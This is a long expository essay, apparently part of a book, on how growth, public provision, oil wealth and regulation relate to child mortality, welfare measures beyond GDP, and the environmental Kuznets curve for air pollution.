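In a 1989 book the economists Jean Drèze and Amartya Sen looked at the ten developing countries that had made the largest percentage cuts in child mortality between 1960 and 1985. Five of them, Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, had grown fast and spent part of the proceeds on health and schools. The other five, Chile, China, Costa Rica, Cuba and Jamaica, had provided these services without waiting to become rich. Drèze and Sen called the first route growth-mediated and the second support-led.

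Fast growth alone did not put a country among the ten. In Outlook India's *Putting Growth In Its Place*, Drèze and Sen recall using Brazil as their example of "unaimed opulence", growth pursued without much attention to who shares in it. Brazil's income nearly tripled between 1960 and 1990, but its infant mortality fell only as much as the average for developing countries.

A poor country can afford the support-led route because nurses and teachers cost less where everyone earns less. If a country employs one health worker for every 500 people and pays each worker twice the average income, their wages come to 0.4 percent of national income, whether the average person earns $500 or $50,000. Imported drugs and machines cost more relative to income in a poor country, but vaccinating children and teaching mothers hygiene require few of them.

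Sri Lanka's governments subsidised rice from the 1940s and ran free clinics and schools. By 1990 the country's infant mortality was 19 per 1,000 live births, compared with 28 in the median country in the next richer income group. The Indian state of Kerala followed similar policies, with an average income no higher than India's. Its infant mortality in 1991 was about 16 per 1,000, while the rate for India as a whole was about 80.

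In *On "Hunger and Public Action"*, a review of Drèze and Sen's book, Ravallion (1992) says that writers on hunger broadly agreed on aims and methods but disagreed about how much weight to give growth. According to Pritchett and Summers, he and Sudhir Anand then found that the average effect of income on health came entirely through less poverty and more public spending on health. If so, the two routes differ mainly in where the money for clinics comes from, and growth that neither reaches the poor nor pays for clinics does little for survival.

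Health improved under both elected and authoritarian governments. Sri Lanka and Kerala had competitive elections, with universal suffrage in Sri Lanka since 1931 and parties in Kerala competing over land reform, schools and clinics. China and Cuba took the support-led route under one-party rule, and Chile kept cutting child mortality under a military dictatorship. Most of the fall in South Korea's infant mortality came before South Koreans could freely elect a president in 1987. Even without pressure from voters, a government that wanted to export manufactured goods had reasons to want healthy workers who could read.

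Drèze and Sen's comparison of China and India shows that elections did protect people from famine. China's famine of 1959–61 killed about 30 million people, on the estimate they use. Newspapers could not report it, and no opposition party could demand that the government change course. India, with a free press and elections, had no famine on that scale after independence. Yet its ordinary death rate stayed so far above China's that, by their calculation, the extra deaths exceeded the famine's toll every eight years or so. A famine can bring down an elected government, but newspapers and voters more easily overlook hunger that kills a few more children in every village each year.

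### Schools before votes

Schooling expanded without elections even more often than health care did. The political scientist Agustina Paglayan assembled data on 109 countries over 200 years and reported in 2021 that becoming a democracy had, on average, little or no effect on primary school enrolment. Governments typically began running primary schools almost a century before becoming democratic. In three-quarters of the countries that democratised, most children already had access to a primary school. Democracy could increase enrolment where most children lacked access, much as new voters changed public spending in the suffrage studies, but such cases were rare.

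Autocrats had several reasons to build schools, including industry and national unity, but Paglayan emphasizes obedience. In later work she found that primary schooling tended to expand after civil wars in Europe and Latin America. After Chile's civil war of 1859, the central government built up schooling in the provinces that had rebelled. She argues that it did this to teach respect for authority, not as a concession. In 1763, Prussia's king ordered rural children to attend school, long before his kingdom had much industry.

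This is a form of complementarity, though schools served the state's security as well as production. It has a limit like the one on clean air in a society that wants only output. A ruler who wants obedient subjects needs children to attend school and absorb its rules, but does not need them to think critically or learn much mathematics. Enrolment figures do not record which kind of schooling children got, so the rise in enrolment since 1945 overstates what many of them learned.

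Even in Kerala, the commitment to public schooling began under a monarchy. In 1817 the ruler of Travancore, a kingdom that later became part of the state, declared that the government should pay for its people's education. The government fell far short of this at the time, and missionaries, lower-caste movements and elected governments later did much to bring about near-universal literacy.

### Oil money and child deaths

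South Korea's rulers needed workers, and Prussia's needed soldiers and taxpayers. A government funded by oil may need very few of its people for any of these purposes. In 1990, 97 of every 1,000 babies died in Gabon, an oil exporter in central Africa. That was five times the rate in Sri Lanka, which was a poorer country.

Its neighbour Equatorial Guinea is a starker case. Oil companies found a large field off its coast in 1995, and within about a decade the country had one of the highest incomes per person in Africa. The table compares it with two much poorer countries and three other oil producers. The figures are United Nations estimates published in 2015, and incomes are adjusted for local prices.

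| Country | Income per person, 2014 | Deaths before age five per 1,000 births, 1990 | Deaths before age five per 1,000 births, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equatorial Guinea | $21,000 | 190 | 94 |
| Bangladesh | $3,200 | 144 | 38 |
| Rwanda | $1,500 | 152 | 42 |
| Oman | $35,000 | 39 | 12 |
| United Arab Emirates | $61,000 | 17 | 7 |
| Norway | $65,000 | 9 | 3 |

Equatorial Guinea had about 14 times Rwanda's income and more than twice its child mortality. If Rwanda had been as rich as Equatorial Guinea, its child mortality would have been 14 to 25 per 1,000, by Pritchett and Summers's estimate. Equatorial Guinea records few births and deaths reliably, so its figures are rough, but errors are unlikely to explain a gap this wide. Its child mortality halved over 25 years, while Bangladesh and Rwanda cut theirs by nearly three-quarters.

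Offshore oil needs few local workers, so illness among the population barely affects production. An exception on the island of Bioko supports this explanation. Marathon Oil, an American company that ran a gas plant there, helped pay for a malaria campaign from 2004. Within four years, deaths before age five fell from 152 to 55 per 1,000 births. Marathon had staff on the island, which gave it a reason to control malaria. The government could have afforded such a campaign years earlier, and the president's son bought a $30 million house in California in 2006.

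A rentier state gets most of its income from natural resources rather than from taxes on its people's work. Michael Ross made the best-known case against such states in 2001. Using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, he found that oil exporters were less democratic than otherwise similar countries, and not only in the Middle East. A government with oil can keep taxes low, which gives people less reason to demand a say in how it spends. It can also buy support with public jobs and subsidies, and hire soldiers to suppress remaining opposition. Oil also creates few of the factory and office jobs in which people gain skills and learn to organise. Some writers now extend the argument to income from artificial intelligence.

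Deaton makes a related claim in VoxEU's *Great escape death and deprivation*, that foreign aid harms people in countries whose governments get most of their money from it. Rwanda fits this view poorly, because donors funded much of its government's budget while its child mortality was falling fast.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the argument about oil in 2011. A badly governed country may depend on oil because few other industries can grow there, so bad government may cause the dependence rather than result from it. They followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases back to the nineteenth century, and found that countries did not become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began only in the 1970s, when many governments took over foreign oil companies and began keeping most of the profits.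 Data from earlier decades would then hide the effect, because the companies were still taking much of the money.

Equatorial Guinea was a dictatorship long before it had oil. President Teodoro Obiang seized power in 1979 from his uncle, who was also a dictator, and was still president 30 years after the country found oil. Norway was a democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. It has saved much of the revenue in a public fund and still taxes its citizens heavily. Both cases fit Haber and Menaldo's claim that oil does not create dictatorships, but Equatorial Guinea also fits a narrower version of Ross's argument, in which oil money helps an existing dictator stay in power.

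Diamonds gave Botswana one of the fastest growth rates in the world, but the mines employed few rural people, and growth did little for most of them at first. One study found that rural incomes fell by 5 percent a year between 1974 and 1981. The government faced competitive elections, however, and when drought struck in the 1980s, Drèze and Sen report, parties sought votes by promising relief. By 1985 about two-thirds of the population received free food, and the government employed tens of thousands of labourers on public works.

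Rulers in the Gulf monarchies have also looked after people who cannot vote them out. Oman had three modern schools in 1970, when a new sultan took power during a rebellion in the south. In 2010 the UN Development Programme ranked it first among 135 countries for progress in health, schooling and income since 1970. Gulf rulers had a lot of money per citizen and good reason to fear revolt, so clinics, schools and public jobs were a sensible way to buy loyalty. Obiang had less money per person and relied more on his security forces. Political voice seems the more dependable protection where the economy does not need most people's labour, because a ruler who provides benefits to stay safe can withdraw them once he feels safe.

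The Gulf states provide more for citizens than for migrant workers, even though production depends more on the migrants. The need for labor therefore does not explain who is cared for. Migrants build the towers and run the refineries, and they make up more than four-fifths of the population in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Citizens get free schools and generous benefits, though many hold government jobs that the economy could spare. A migrant who falls ill or complains can lose his job, and often the right to stay in the country with it.

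## Measuring welfare directly since 1972: does it part from GDP?

When some goods rise and others fall, whether people gain on balance depends on how much each good matters. Separate records of health, leisure and wildlife cannot show that, so since 1972 economists have tried to combine the goods into one total and compare it with GDP. Some of these totals stop rising while GDP keeps growing, and others grow faster than GDP. The totals differ mainly because economists included different goods and priced them differently.

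### The Measure of Economic Welfare

By the late 1960s, critics of economic growth were saying that it no longer did Americans much good. In *Is Growth Obsolete?*, Nordhaus and Tobin (1972) tested this claim by reworking the US national accounts to measure consumption instead of production. They called the result the Measure of Economic Welfare (MEW).

They took out spending on police, defence and commuting, because people buy these things only to make other things possible. They added leisure, housework and the use people get each year from cars and appliances they already own. They also subtracted the unpleasantness of city life, which they inferred from city dwellers' higher pay. As with Williamson's estimate for coal smoke, the extra pay understates the harm if dirty air also makes workers less productive.

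Leisure and housework make up most of the total, so the result depends heavily on how we value an hour of leisure. Suppose a worker has 2,000 free hours in both 1929 and 1965, and her real wage doubles in between. Her leisure doubles in value if each hour is worth the wage she gives up, but stays the same if an hour of rest is worth the same whatever she earns. Nordhaus and Tobin calculated MEW both ways and preferred the more cautious assumption for leisure.

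On that version, MEW per person grew by 1.1 percent a year between 1929 and 1965, while the conventional measure grew by 1.7 percent. They concluded that output growth overstated progress but that progress was real. The economist Herman Daly and the theologian John Cobb later pointed out that the result depends on the years chosen. Between 1947 and 1965, MEW grew by only about 0.4 percent a year, while output grew by about 2.2 percent.

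### From consumption to "genuine progress"

Daly and Cobb published their own total in 1989, the Index of Sustainable Economic Welfare (ISEW). In 1995 Redefining Progress, an American think tank, expanded it into the Genuine Progress Indicator (GPI). The GPI starts from household consumption and adjusts it line by line:

| Step | Lines in the GPI |
|---|---|
| Adjust consumption | Lower it if income inequality has risen since a base year, raise it if inequality has fallen |
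| Add unpaid work | Housework, parenting, volunteering |
| Add services of lasting goods | Yearly use of appliances, cars and public roads |
| Subtract purchases of lasting goods | The price of those appliances and cars |
| Subtract social costs | Crime, family breakdown, commuting, car accidents, underemployment, lost leisure |
| Subtract environmental costs | Air, water and noise pollution; lost wetlands, farmland and old forest; depletion of oil, gas and coal; long-term damage from burning fuel; damage to the ozone layer |
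| Add or subtract investment | Net change in buildings and machines; net lending to or borrowing from abroad |

A new car enters the GPI several times. The GPI subtracts its price in the year of purchase and adds back part of its value for each year that someone drives it. It then subtracts the costs of commuting, accidents, fumes and fuel. The ISEW includes most of the same items but leaves out volunteering, crime, family breakdown, lost leisure and underemployment. It also counts part of what governments spend on health and education.

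Neither index directly counts longer lives. A country that cut child deaths by three-quarters would score higher only if people also consumed more or did more unpaid work. That is a serious omission in a measure of welfare, since health is the unmeasured good that improved most over the same decades.

### The threshold hypothesis

Early studies found that the ISEW rose with output until the 1970s or early 1980s and then levelled off or fell. In 1995 the Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef drew on this pattern to propose the threshold hypothesis, which holds that growth in every society improves the quality of life up to a point, beyond which more growth may make it worse. The economic reasoning, which Lawn (2005) gives in *An Assessment of the Valuation Methods*, is that once an economy is large enough, further growth does more harm than good.

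Later studies found the same pattern. *Measuring progress* (2021) reviews national indices for a dozen places, including Sweden, Chile, Thailand and the United States, and finds that in many of them the index followed GDP for a time and then stabilised or declined. In 2013 Ida Kubiszewski and colleagues combined GPI estimates for 17 countries with just over half the world's people. Their estimate of global GPI per person peaked in 1978, while GDP per person kept rising. Comparing countries, they found that GPI per person stopped rising once GDP per person passed about $7,000.

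If these figures are right, they are the best evidence in the record that pursuing output eventually does people more harm than good. The turning point would be at an income that rich countries passed long ago.

### Can the method produce the threshold?

The economist Eric Neumayer doubts that the gap between GDP and welfare indices such as the ISEW and GPI is real. In *On the methodology of ISEW, GPI and related measures*, he questions how the indices treat long-term environmental damage, the depletion of oil and minerals, and inequality. On his view, the gap may be an artefact of these methods.

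His objection on long-term damage is easiest to follow with numbers. Suppose an economy's benefits start at 100 and grow by 2 percent a year, and each year's production does 3 units of new damage. The index could be built by subtracting only the new damage each year, or by subtracting all the damage since the start.

| Year | Benefits | Minus that year's damage | Minus accumulated damage |
|---|---|---|---|
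| 1 | 102 | 99 | 99 |
| 10 | 122 | 119 | 92 |
| 20 | 149 | 146 | 89 |
| 40 | 221 | 218 | 101 |

After 20 years, the same economy is either 46 percent better off than at the start or 11 percent worse off, depending on whether each year's charge for long-term damage is counted once or carried forward into every later year. Daly and Cobb carried the charges forward from 1900, at 50 cents for each barrel of oil or the equivalent in other fuels.

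Defenders of the indices reply that damage should count for as long as it lasts. A drained wetland gives no flood protection in the year it is drained or in any later year. The indices already count a refrigerator's services every year until it wears out, so consistency seems to require counting a loss every year it persists.

The defenders' reply is right when the price covers one year of harm, but not when it covers all future harm. If a wetland prevents $3 of flooding a year, the index should subtract $3 in every year that the wetland is gone. At an interest rate of 3 percent, a permanent service of $3 a year is worth $100 today, so the index could instead subtract $100 once. If it subtracts $100 every year, it overstates the damage more than thirtyfold. Economists usually price a tonne of carbon dioxide at the sum of all the harm it will do, so Neumayer is right about carbon, because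 an index that subtracts this price every year counts the same harm repeatedly.

The accumulating method also doesn't produce a lasting decline by itself. In the example, the index falls for about 21 years and then recovers, because 2 percent of a growing total eventually exceeds 3. For welfare to keep falling, the yearly damage has to grow as well, and whether it does is an empirical question that the choice of accounting method can't settle.

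To account for depletion, some versions deduct the cost of replacing each barrel of oil with renewable fuel, and assume that this cost rises by 3 percent a year. If a country burned the same amount of oil every year, its deduction would double in about 24 years. The assumption now looks wrong because solar and wind power have become much cheaper.

The inequality line divides consumption by an index of inequality. If that index rises by 10 percent, measured welfare drops by about 9 percent. Nothing in the method justifies a drop of 9 percent rather than 3 or 20. Inequality rose in the United States from the 1970s onward, so this line also helps explain why the welfare index flattened about when it did.

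Supporters of the indices have taken the criticism seriously. Lawn (2003) suggests that ecological economists, himself included, may have had a "subconscious desire to design an index to vindicate their own threshold hypothesis", and tries to answer the charge.

A more recent paper, *Max-Neef's 'Threshold Hypothesis'*, argues that nobody can really test the claim as Max-Neef worded it, presumably because a country that keeps improving may just not have reached its threshold. It then tests a weaker version on all the available ISEW data and on surveys of life satisfaction, and finds support in neither. It also warns that the national studies use inconsistent methods. The 17-country result has the same problem because it was built from such studies, so it cannot confirm them independently. The indices show that environmental costs are large enough to matter, but they are weak evidence that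 growth has made people worse off overall.

### What share of American consumption would you accept?

In *Beyond GDP? Welfare across Countries and Time* (2010, revised 2015), Charles Jones and Peter Klenow start from a theory of what people want instead of a list of corrections. They imagine someone who is about to live as a random person in France, without knowing whether he will be rich or poor, idle or overworked, or how long he will live. They ask what fraction of American consumption, which they call λ (lambda), would make him equally content to live as a random American.

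In the simplest version, with asterisks marking the American values,

log λ = [(e − e\*) / e\*] × (ū + log c + v(ℓ) − σ²/2)
 + (log c − log c\*)
 + (v(ℓ) − v(ℓ\*))
 − (σ² − σ\*²)/2

Here e is life expectancy, c is average consumption, ℓ is leisure, v(ℓ) is the value of leisure and σ² measures how unequally people consume. The first line is the gain or loss from living longer or shorter than Americans, weighted by how good a year of life is. The other lines compare consumption, leisure and inequality.

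The constant ū sets the value of being alive at all. Jones and Klenow chose it so that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American is worth $6 million, in line with studies of how much pay people demand for dangerous work. With average American consumption set to 1, that gives ū = 5. French lives were about 3.5 percent longer than American lives, and a French year is worth about 4.3 on this scale. Multiplying the two shows that longevity adds roughly 15 percent to French welfare.

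Their main figures use household surveys and also count inequality in working hours. In the French comparison, a log point is roughly 1 percent:

| | France, 2005 | United States | Effect on French welfare relative to income (log points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy (years) | 80.1 | 77.4 | +15.5 |
| Consumption as a share of income | 0.79 | 0.90 | −15.2 |
| Hours worked per person per year | 535 | 877 | +8.3 |
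| Inequality of consumption (standard deviation of logs) | 0.42 | 0.54 | +10.2 |
| Inequality of hours worked (standard deviation) | 747 | 1,091 | +12.4 |

French income per person was 67 percent of the American level, but French welfare was 92 percent. On this measure, Europeans' extra free time makes up for part of the output they gave up by working less.

Across 13 countries, welfare and GDP per person have a correlation of 0.98, yet the typical country's welfare differs from its relative income by about 35 percent. Gaps of that size barely affect the correlation because the richest country in the sample had more than 64 times the income of the poorest. The high correlation is also unsurprising, since consumption is the largest component of λ and follows income closely. GDP is a good guide to which country is better off when incomes are far apart, as in Italy and India, but a poor one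 when they are closer, as in France and the United States.

Most of the poorer countries have lower welfare than their incomes suggest. Russia had 37 percent of American income but 21 percent of American welfare, mainly because Russians lived only 67 years on average. South Africa had 16 percent of American income and 7 percent of American welfare.

Measured welfare grew faster than GDP in seven countries between the 1980s and the mid-2000s. Welfare grew by 3.1 percent a year, while income grew by 2.1 percent. Longer lives account for the difference. In the United States, longer working hours and rising inequality reduced welfare growth by about 0.4 points a year, but rising life expectancy added 0.9 points.

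This looks like the opposite of the threshold hypothesis, but it doesn't show that growth made people live longer. Preston attributed most of the mid-century gain in life expectancy to changes other than income, and the same may be true of later decades. The American data also stop in 2006. According to the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026), healthy life expectancy in Northern America began to stagnate in the early 2010s and was falling before the COVID-19 pandemic, while GDP kept growing.

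Jones and Klenow's main formula weights a lost year of life by how well people in that country live, which is hard to accept. Like GDP, it counts poor people's losses for less. Malawi's life expectancy of 50 lowers its welfare by 39 log points, while South Africa's, at 61, lowers its welfare by 55. On this basis the average American is about 106 times as well off as the average Malawian. If Jones and Klenow weight the lost years by the value of an American year instead, the ratio rises to 796.

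Jones and Klenow (2016) also acknowledge, in *Appendix for "Beyond GDP?"*, that their measure applies one set of preferences to every country and leaves out illness and the natural environment. The GPI subtracts environmental damage but ignores longer lives. A total that included both would presumably grow faster than the GPI and more slowly than λ. Whether it would grow faster or more slowly than GDP depends on how natural losses are priced, and nobody has agreed on those prices.

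### Asking people how they feel

Asking people how happy or satisfied they are avoids the problem of prices. Easterlin published the best-known result from such surveys, now called the Easterlin paradox, in 1974. Richer Americans were happier than poorer ones in any given year, but average happiness in the United States did not rise between 1946 and 1970, even though incomes did.

His explanation was that people judge their income against other people's. A clerk who earns 20 percent more than his neighbours feels well off. If everyone's pay doubles, he still earns 20 percent more than they do and feels no better. If this is right, Jones and Klenow overstate the benefit of rising consumption. They say they did not experiment with preferences of this kind.

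In 2008 Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the paradox with surveys from many more countries. They found that people in rich countries were clearly more satisfied than people in poor ones. Each doubling of income came with about the same increase in satisfaction, and they found no income at which the increase stopped. The increase per doubling was about the same between countries as between individuals within a country. If only relative income mattered, it should have been much smaller between countries.

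Japan had been the standard example of a flat trend over time, because its income multiplied after the war while reported satisfaction seemed not to change. Stevenson and Wolfers found that the wording of the Japanese survey question had changed several times, and that satisfaction rose within the periods when it stayed the same. They accepted that the United States remained an exception.

A real effect of growth on satisfaction could easily go unnoticed in surveys over time. On their estimates, doubling income raises satisfaction by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Thirty years of 2 percent growth would therefore add about a fifth of a standard deviation, or perhaps 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10. A recession, a change of wording or a different order of questions can hide a change that small. People may also reinterpret the scale as life improves, so that a 7 in 2000 describes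 a better life than a 7 in 1950 did.

Easterlin replied that satisfaction rises and falls with the business cycle, which in a short series can look like an effect of growth. He found that over ten years or more, countries that grew faster had no larger gains in happiness. He and his colleagues also pointed to China, where output per person at least quadrupled between 1990 and 2010 but life satisfaction ended no higher than it began. They blamed the loss of secure jobs and of the benefits that came with them.

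Stevenson and Wolfers have the stronger case on differences between countries, though those differences may partly reflect health or good government rather than income itself. The evidence on changes over time is more evenly balanced. Even on Easterlin's reading, satisfaction usually stays flat as output grows. That would mean a good deal of effort was wasted, but it is not the decline in satisfaction that Max-Neef's threshold would imply.

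### What governments have adopted

No government has replaced GDP with any of these totals. The 2025 System of National Accounts gives well-being and sustainability more attention than the 2008 edition did. It subtracts natural resource depletion when calculating net domestic product, but not GDP. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP calls the new emphasis promising but expects many countries to struggle to fully apply the changes by the 2030 target date.

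The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed that group in May 2025, and it presented its final report on 7 May 2026. The group proposes a dashboard of 31 indicators, nearly half of them from the UN's existing development goals. The dashboard includes healthy life expectancy, loneliness, time spent on unpaid care, fine particles in city air, the richest 1 percent's share of wealth and the intactness of local wildlife. Guterres asked for metrics that match "our actual goals — not proxy measures", in remarks carried in the Daily Tribune's *Bring the GDP Dashboard's indicators to life* (2026).

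A dashboard doesn't show whether a country is better off overall when some indicators rise and others fall. The group therefore recommended developing a few headline totals, but it could not agree on one and described two possibilities. One raises household income per person if inequality is below a fixed world median and lowers it if inequality is above. The other also reduces the figure when health, the environment or another good falls short of a benchmark, an idea similar to Jones and Klenow's.

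The obstacle is still how to choose the weights. The UN's Human Development Index gives income, health and education equal weight, which is easy to explain but, as the group says, essentially arbitrary. Experts or public meetings could choose the weights, but the result would depend on who attended. Researchers could also infer them from what people choose or from what goes with high life satisfaction, but for many goods nobody has done this well. Fleurbaey (2026) argues in *On dashboards and indicators* that the single figure should come first and determine what belongs on the dashboard, whereas the group, which he advised, started with the dashboard.

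The World Economic Forum (2026) proposes combining an improved GDP with an index of typical household living standards, and the Club of Rome's *Building global consensus beyond GDP* proposes a single indicator with 20 components. Bizikova and Adhikari report that several commentators on the UN proposal expect policymakers to keep using GDP unless they get something equally simple.

UN member states are as divided as the experts. Some want no headline number, some want a few and some want a single index, according to a paper sent to governments on 4 September 2026 (United Nations, 2026). Talks towards a General Assembly resolution are due to resume on 10 November.

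Britain already publishes 59 measures of well-being every year and seven headline measures every quarter, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026). Few countries match that. GDP figures come out every quarter, while several of the UN group's indicators appear two to four years late. A government could damage something these indicators measure, win an election and be well into its next term before the damage appeared in the figures.

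## Pollution and income: the environmental Kuznets curve since 1991

Economists disagree about how to price air pollution, but they can measure whether it increases as a country gets richer. The best-known attempt arose from the debate over the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which the United States, Canada and Mexico were negotiating in the early 1990s. Environmentalists feared that faster growth would pollute Mexico's air. In *Environmental Impacts of a North American Free Trade Agreement*, Grossman and Krueger (1991) compared city readings of three air pollutants in up to 42 countries with each country's income per person. They controlled for each monitor's location, the general trend over time and how much the country traded.

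Sulphur dioxide and smoke increased with income among poorer countries and decreased as income rose among richer ones, peaking at an income of roughly $4,000 to $5,000 per person. The third pollutant, suspended particles, decreased as income rose even among poor countries. Mexico was already near the peak, so the pattern implied that more growth would soon clean its air. Economists called the pattern the environmental Kuznets curve (EKC), because Simon Kuznets had suggested in 1955 that income inequality also rises and then falls as a country develops.

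Many readers took the curve to mean that economic growth would eventually improve the environment. *The Environment* (1992), an article in the American libertarian magazine Reason, presented the study as good news for both free traders and environmentalists. The economist Wilfred Beckerman wrote in the same year that becoming rich was "the best – and probably the only – way" for most countries to get a decent environment. Bruce Bartlett argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that environmental regulation might be making the environment worse by slowing growth. According to Gallagher's *Economic Integration and the Environment in Mexico*, supporters of NAFTA also used the curve in the debates over the treaty.

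In a 1995 paper that Torras and Boyce quote at length in *Income, inequality, and pollution* (1998), Grossman and Krueger discussed how economic growth might reduce pollution and saw "no reason to believe the process is an automatic one". They suspected that richer citizens demanded stricter rules, and that these rules reduced air pollution.

### Calculating the turning point

Most later studies estimate the curve in this form:

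ln(E/P) = a + b ln y + c (ln y)²

E/P is emissions per person, y is income per person, and a can differ between countries and years. The slope of the curve is b + 2c ln y, which is roughly the percentage change in emissions per person when income rises by 1 percent. If b is positive and c is negative, the slope starts out positive and falls as income rises. Emissions peak where it reaches zero:

b + 2c ln y\* = 0, so ln y\* = −b/2c and y\* = exp(−b/2c)

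With b = 8.987 and c = −0.5, ln y\* is 8.987 and the turning point is about $8,000. The whole curve then looks like this:

| Income per person | Emissions per person, as a share of the peak | Effect of 1 percent more income |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 38% | +1.4% |
| $4,000 | 79% | +0.7% |
| $8,000 | 100% | none |
| $16,000 | 79% | −0.7% |
| $32,000 | 38% | −1.4% |

Small errors in the estimates can move the turning point a long way because the formula takes an exponential. If c were −0.45 instead of −0.5 and b stayed the same, the turning point would be about $21,700, and at −0.4 it would be about $75,700. In a real regression, b would usually shift too and offset some of the effect.

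### Turning points that jump with the sample

Stern (2003), in *The Environmental Kuznets Curve*, collected estimates of the turning point for sulphur. Six of them, in 1990 dollars, show the spread:

| Data | Turning point |
|---|---|
| Emissions, 55 rich and poor countries, 1987–88 | $3,137 |
| Concentrations in the air, up to 52 cities, 1977–88 | $4,772–5,965 |
| Emissions, 11 OECD countries, 1970–92 | $8,232 |
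| Emissions, 22 OECD and 8 developing countries, 1979–87 | $10,391–10,620 |
| Emissions, US states, 1929–94 | $22,675 |
| Emissions, 73 rich and poor countries, 1960–90 | $101,166 |

Estimates of the peak differ partly because researchers measured different things. City air can get cleaner while a country's total emissions are still rising, because factories move out of town or build taller chimneys. Most studies of emissions therefore find a peak at a higher income than studies of concentrations do. The estimates also depend on which countries are included. Samples of mostly rich countries tend to show a peak within the range of incomes they cover, while in the largest sample the peak comes at such a high income that, for practical purposes, sulphur emissions rise with income.

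Harbaugh, Levinson and Wilson, in *Reexamining the Empirical Evidence for an Environmental Kuznets Curve* (2002), reanalysed the city readings that Grossman and Krueger had used. The agency that kept the data had since corrected it and added ten more years. For sulphur dioxide, the matched old and new readings had a correlation of only 0.75. Using the corrected readings for the same cities and years raised the income at which pollution peaked from about $4,000 to about $13,700. With every available city and year included, the curve rose from about $9,000 to a peak at about $20,100, higher than the income of any country in the data.

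Harbaugh and colleagues found that smoke still followed an inverted U, with a peak at an income near $6,000, though the peak moved when they changed the method. For sulphur dioxide, the margin of error was wide enough to fit a rising line, a falling line, a U or an inverted U. They concluded that they could not tell from these data whether growth makes the air cleaner or dirtier. They also pointed out that some pollutants have fallen in some countries while the economy grew, which is enough to prove the much weaker claim that growth does not have to make the air dirtier.

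Stern's more technical objection is that income and sulphur emissions both drift over time, and two drifting series can appear related when they are not. Tests for this exist, but few researchers who estimated the curve ran them. When Stern and Roger Perman did, they found that the curve's shape varied greatly between countries, and in many it was a U rather than an inverted U. In his longer treatment, *The Rise and Fall of the Environmental Kuznets Curve*, Stern describes the statistical foundation of the results as "very flimsy".

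He proposed a different account, in which emissions rise with income everywhere, but cleaner technology lowers them each year at every income level. Suppose that 1 percent more income raises emissions by 0.8 percent, and that technology cuts them by 3 percent a year. In a rich country growing by 2 percent a year, emissions fall by about 1.4 percent a year. In a middle-income country growing by 8 percent, they rise by about 3.4 percent. A chart of the two would look like an inverted U, although neither country has a turning point and the rich country's emissions would fall faster if its economy stopped growing.

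### Damage that a later clean-up cannot undo

Kenneth Arrow and ten co-authors, mostly economists and ecologists, objected in 1995 to the reasoning behind the curve. A country can follow it only if the damage done while pollution is rising neither stops growth nor becomes permanent. A river recovers within years once a mill stops dumping in it, but a drained lake or a lost species may not come back however rich the country becomes. They also argued that a government has little reason to act when the harm falls on the poor, on other countries or on people not yet born. This fits the early results, in which local air pollution eventually fell as incomes rose but carbon dioxide did not.

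In simulations that took the curve as given, Stern, Michael Common and Edward Barbier found that global environmental damage would go on rising for a long time. Some early estimates had put the peak near the world's average income, which suggested that pollution was about to fall, but a rich minority pulls that average up, and most people lived well below it. The three researchers made their case against the curve in *Economic growth and environmental degradation* (1996), where they also noted that it treats trade as neutral, as if no country could get cleaner by importing its dirty goods.

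### Scale, composition and technique

Grossman and Krueger had already suggested a more useful way to look at the problem, which is to split any change in pollution into three parts:

change in pollution = scale + composition + technique

Scale is the change in total output. Composition is the shift between dirty products, such as steel, and clean ones, such as furniture. Technique is the change in pollution per unit of the same product. Growth in scale alone tends to raise pollution, so if pollution falls, changes in composition or technique must have outweighed that effect.

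Shapiro and Walker (2015), in *Why is Pollution from U.S. Manufacturing Declining?*, applied this split to American factories, using records for 1,440 products. Between 1990 and 2008, factory emissions of the main air pollutants fell by 60 percent while output grew substantially. Growth in output alone would have raised nitrogen oxide emissions by 20 to 30 percent, and the changing mix of products made little difference to that figure, but actual emissions fell by almost 50 percent. Emissions per unit of a given product must have fallen by around 60 percent, so technique accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

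European figures look similar. West German output grew by about a quarter between 1980 and 1990, and according to a study that Stern cites, changes in the mix of industries reduced sulphur emissions by only 4.5 percent. The rest of the reduction came from cleaner fuel, scrubbers and more efficient use of energy.

Factories might have adopted cleaner methods because the law required it, or because modern plants waste less anyway. Shapiro and Walker built a model of firms to separate these explanations. A firm that pays for filters acts as if its pollution were taxed, and they inferred the size of this implied tax from firms' spending and emissions. The tax per tonne more than doubled between 1990 and 2008. When they changed only regulation in the model and held everything else at 1990 levels, the model reproduced most of the actual fall in emissions. An early version of their paper put the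 share at 75 percent or more. Rising productivity explained very little, because the workers and materials that a more productive plant no longer needs are used in production elsewhere, which also pollutes.

The weak point is that the tax is inferred rather than observed, so anything that made filters cheaper would look like stricter law. One check is that the implied tax on carbon dioxide, which American law hardly regulated in those years, stayed flat. This is reassuring but not decisive, since cheaper sulphur scrubbers would not have cut carbon dioxide either. A better check uses a trading scheme that began in the early 2000s and required large plants in the eastern states to hold permits for nitrogen oxides. The implied tax roughly tripled in the affected industries and states, and only after the scheme began, whereas cheaper equipment would have raised it in other states too.

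Direct comparisons support the view that regulation, and not only rising income, reduces pollution. Under the US Clean Air Act of 1970, counties that failed a national air standard had to impose tougher rules on their factories than counties that met it. The economists Kenneth Chay and Michael Greenstone found that airborne particles and infant deaths both fell faster in the counties that failed. Britain passed its own Clean Air Act in 1956, four years after a December smog killed at least 4,000 Londoners. By then, the British had long been able to afford cleaner fuel.

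### Did dirty production move abroad?

A rich country can also clean its air by closing its steelworks and buying steel from a poorer country. If that is what happened, the poorer country cannot do the same when it gets rich, because no poorer country will be left to make its steel. Economists call a country that attracts polluting industry through weak environmental rules a pollution haven.

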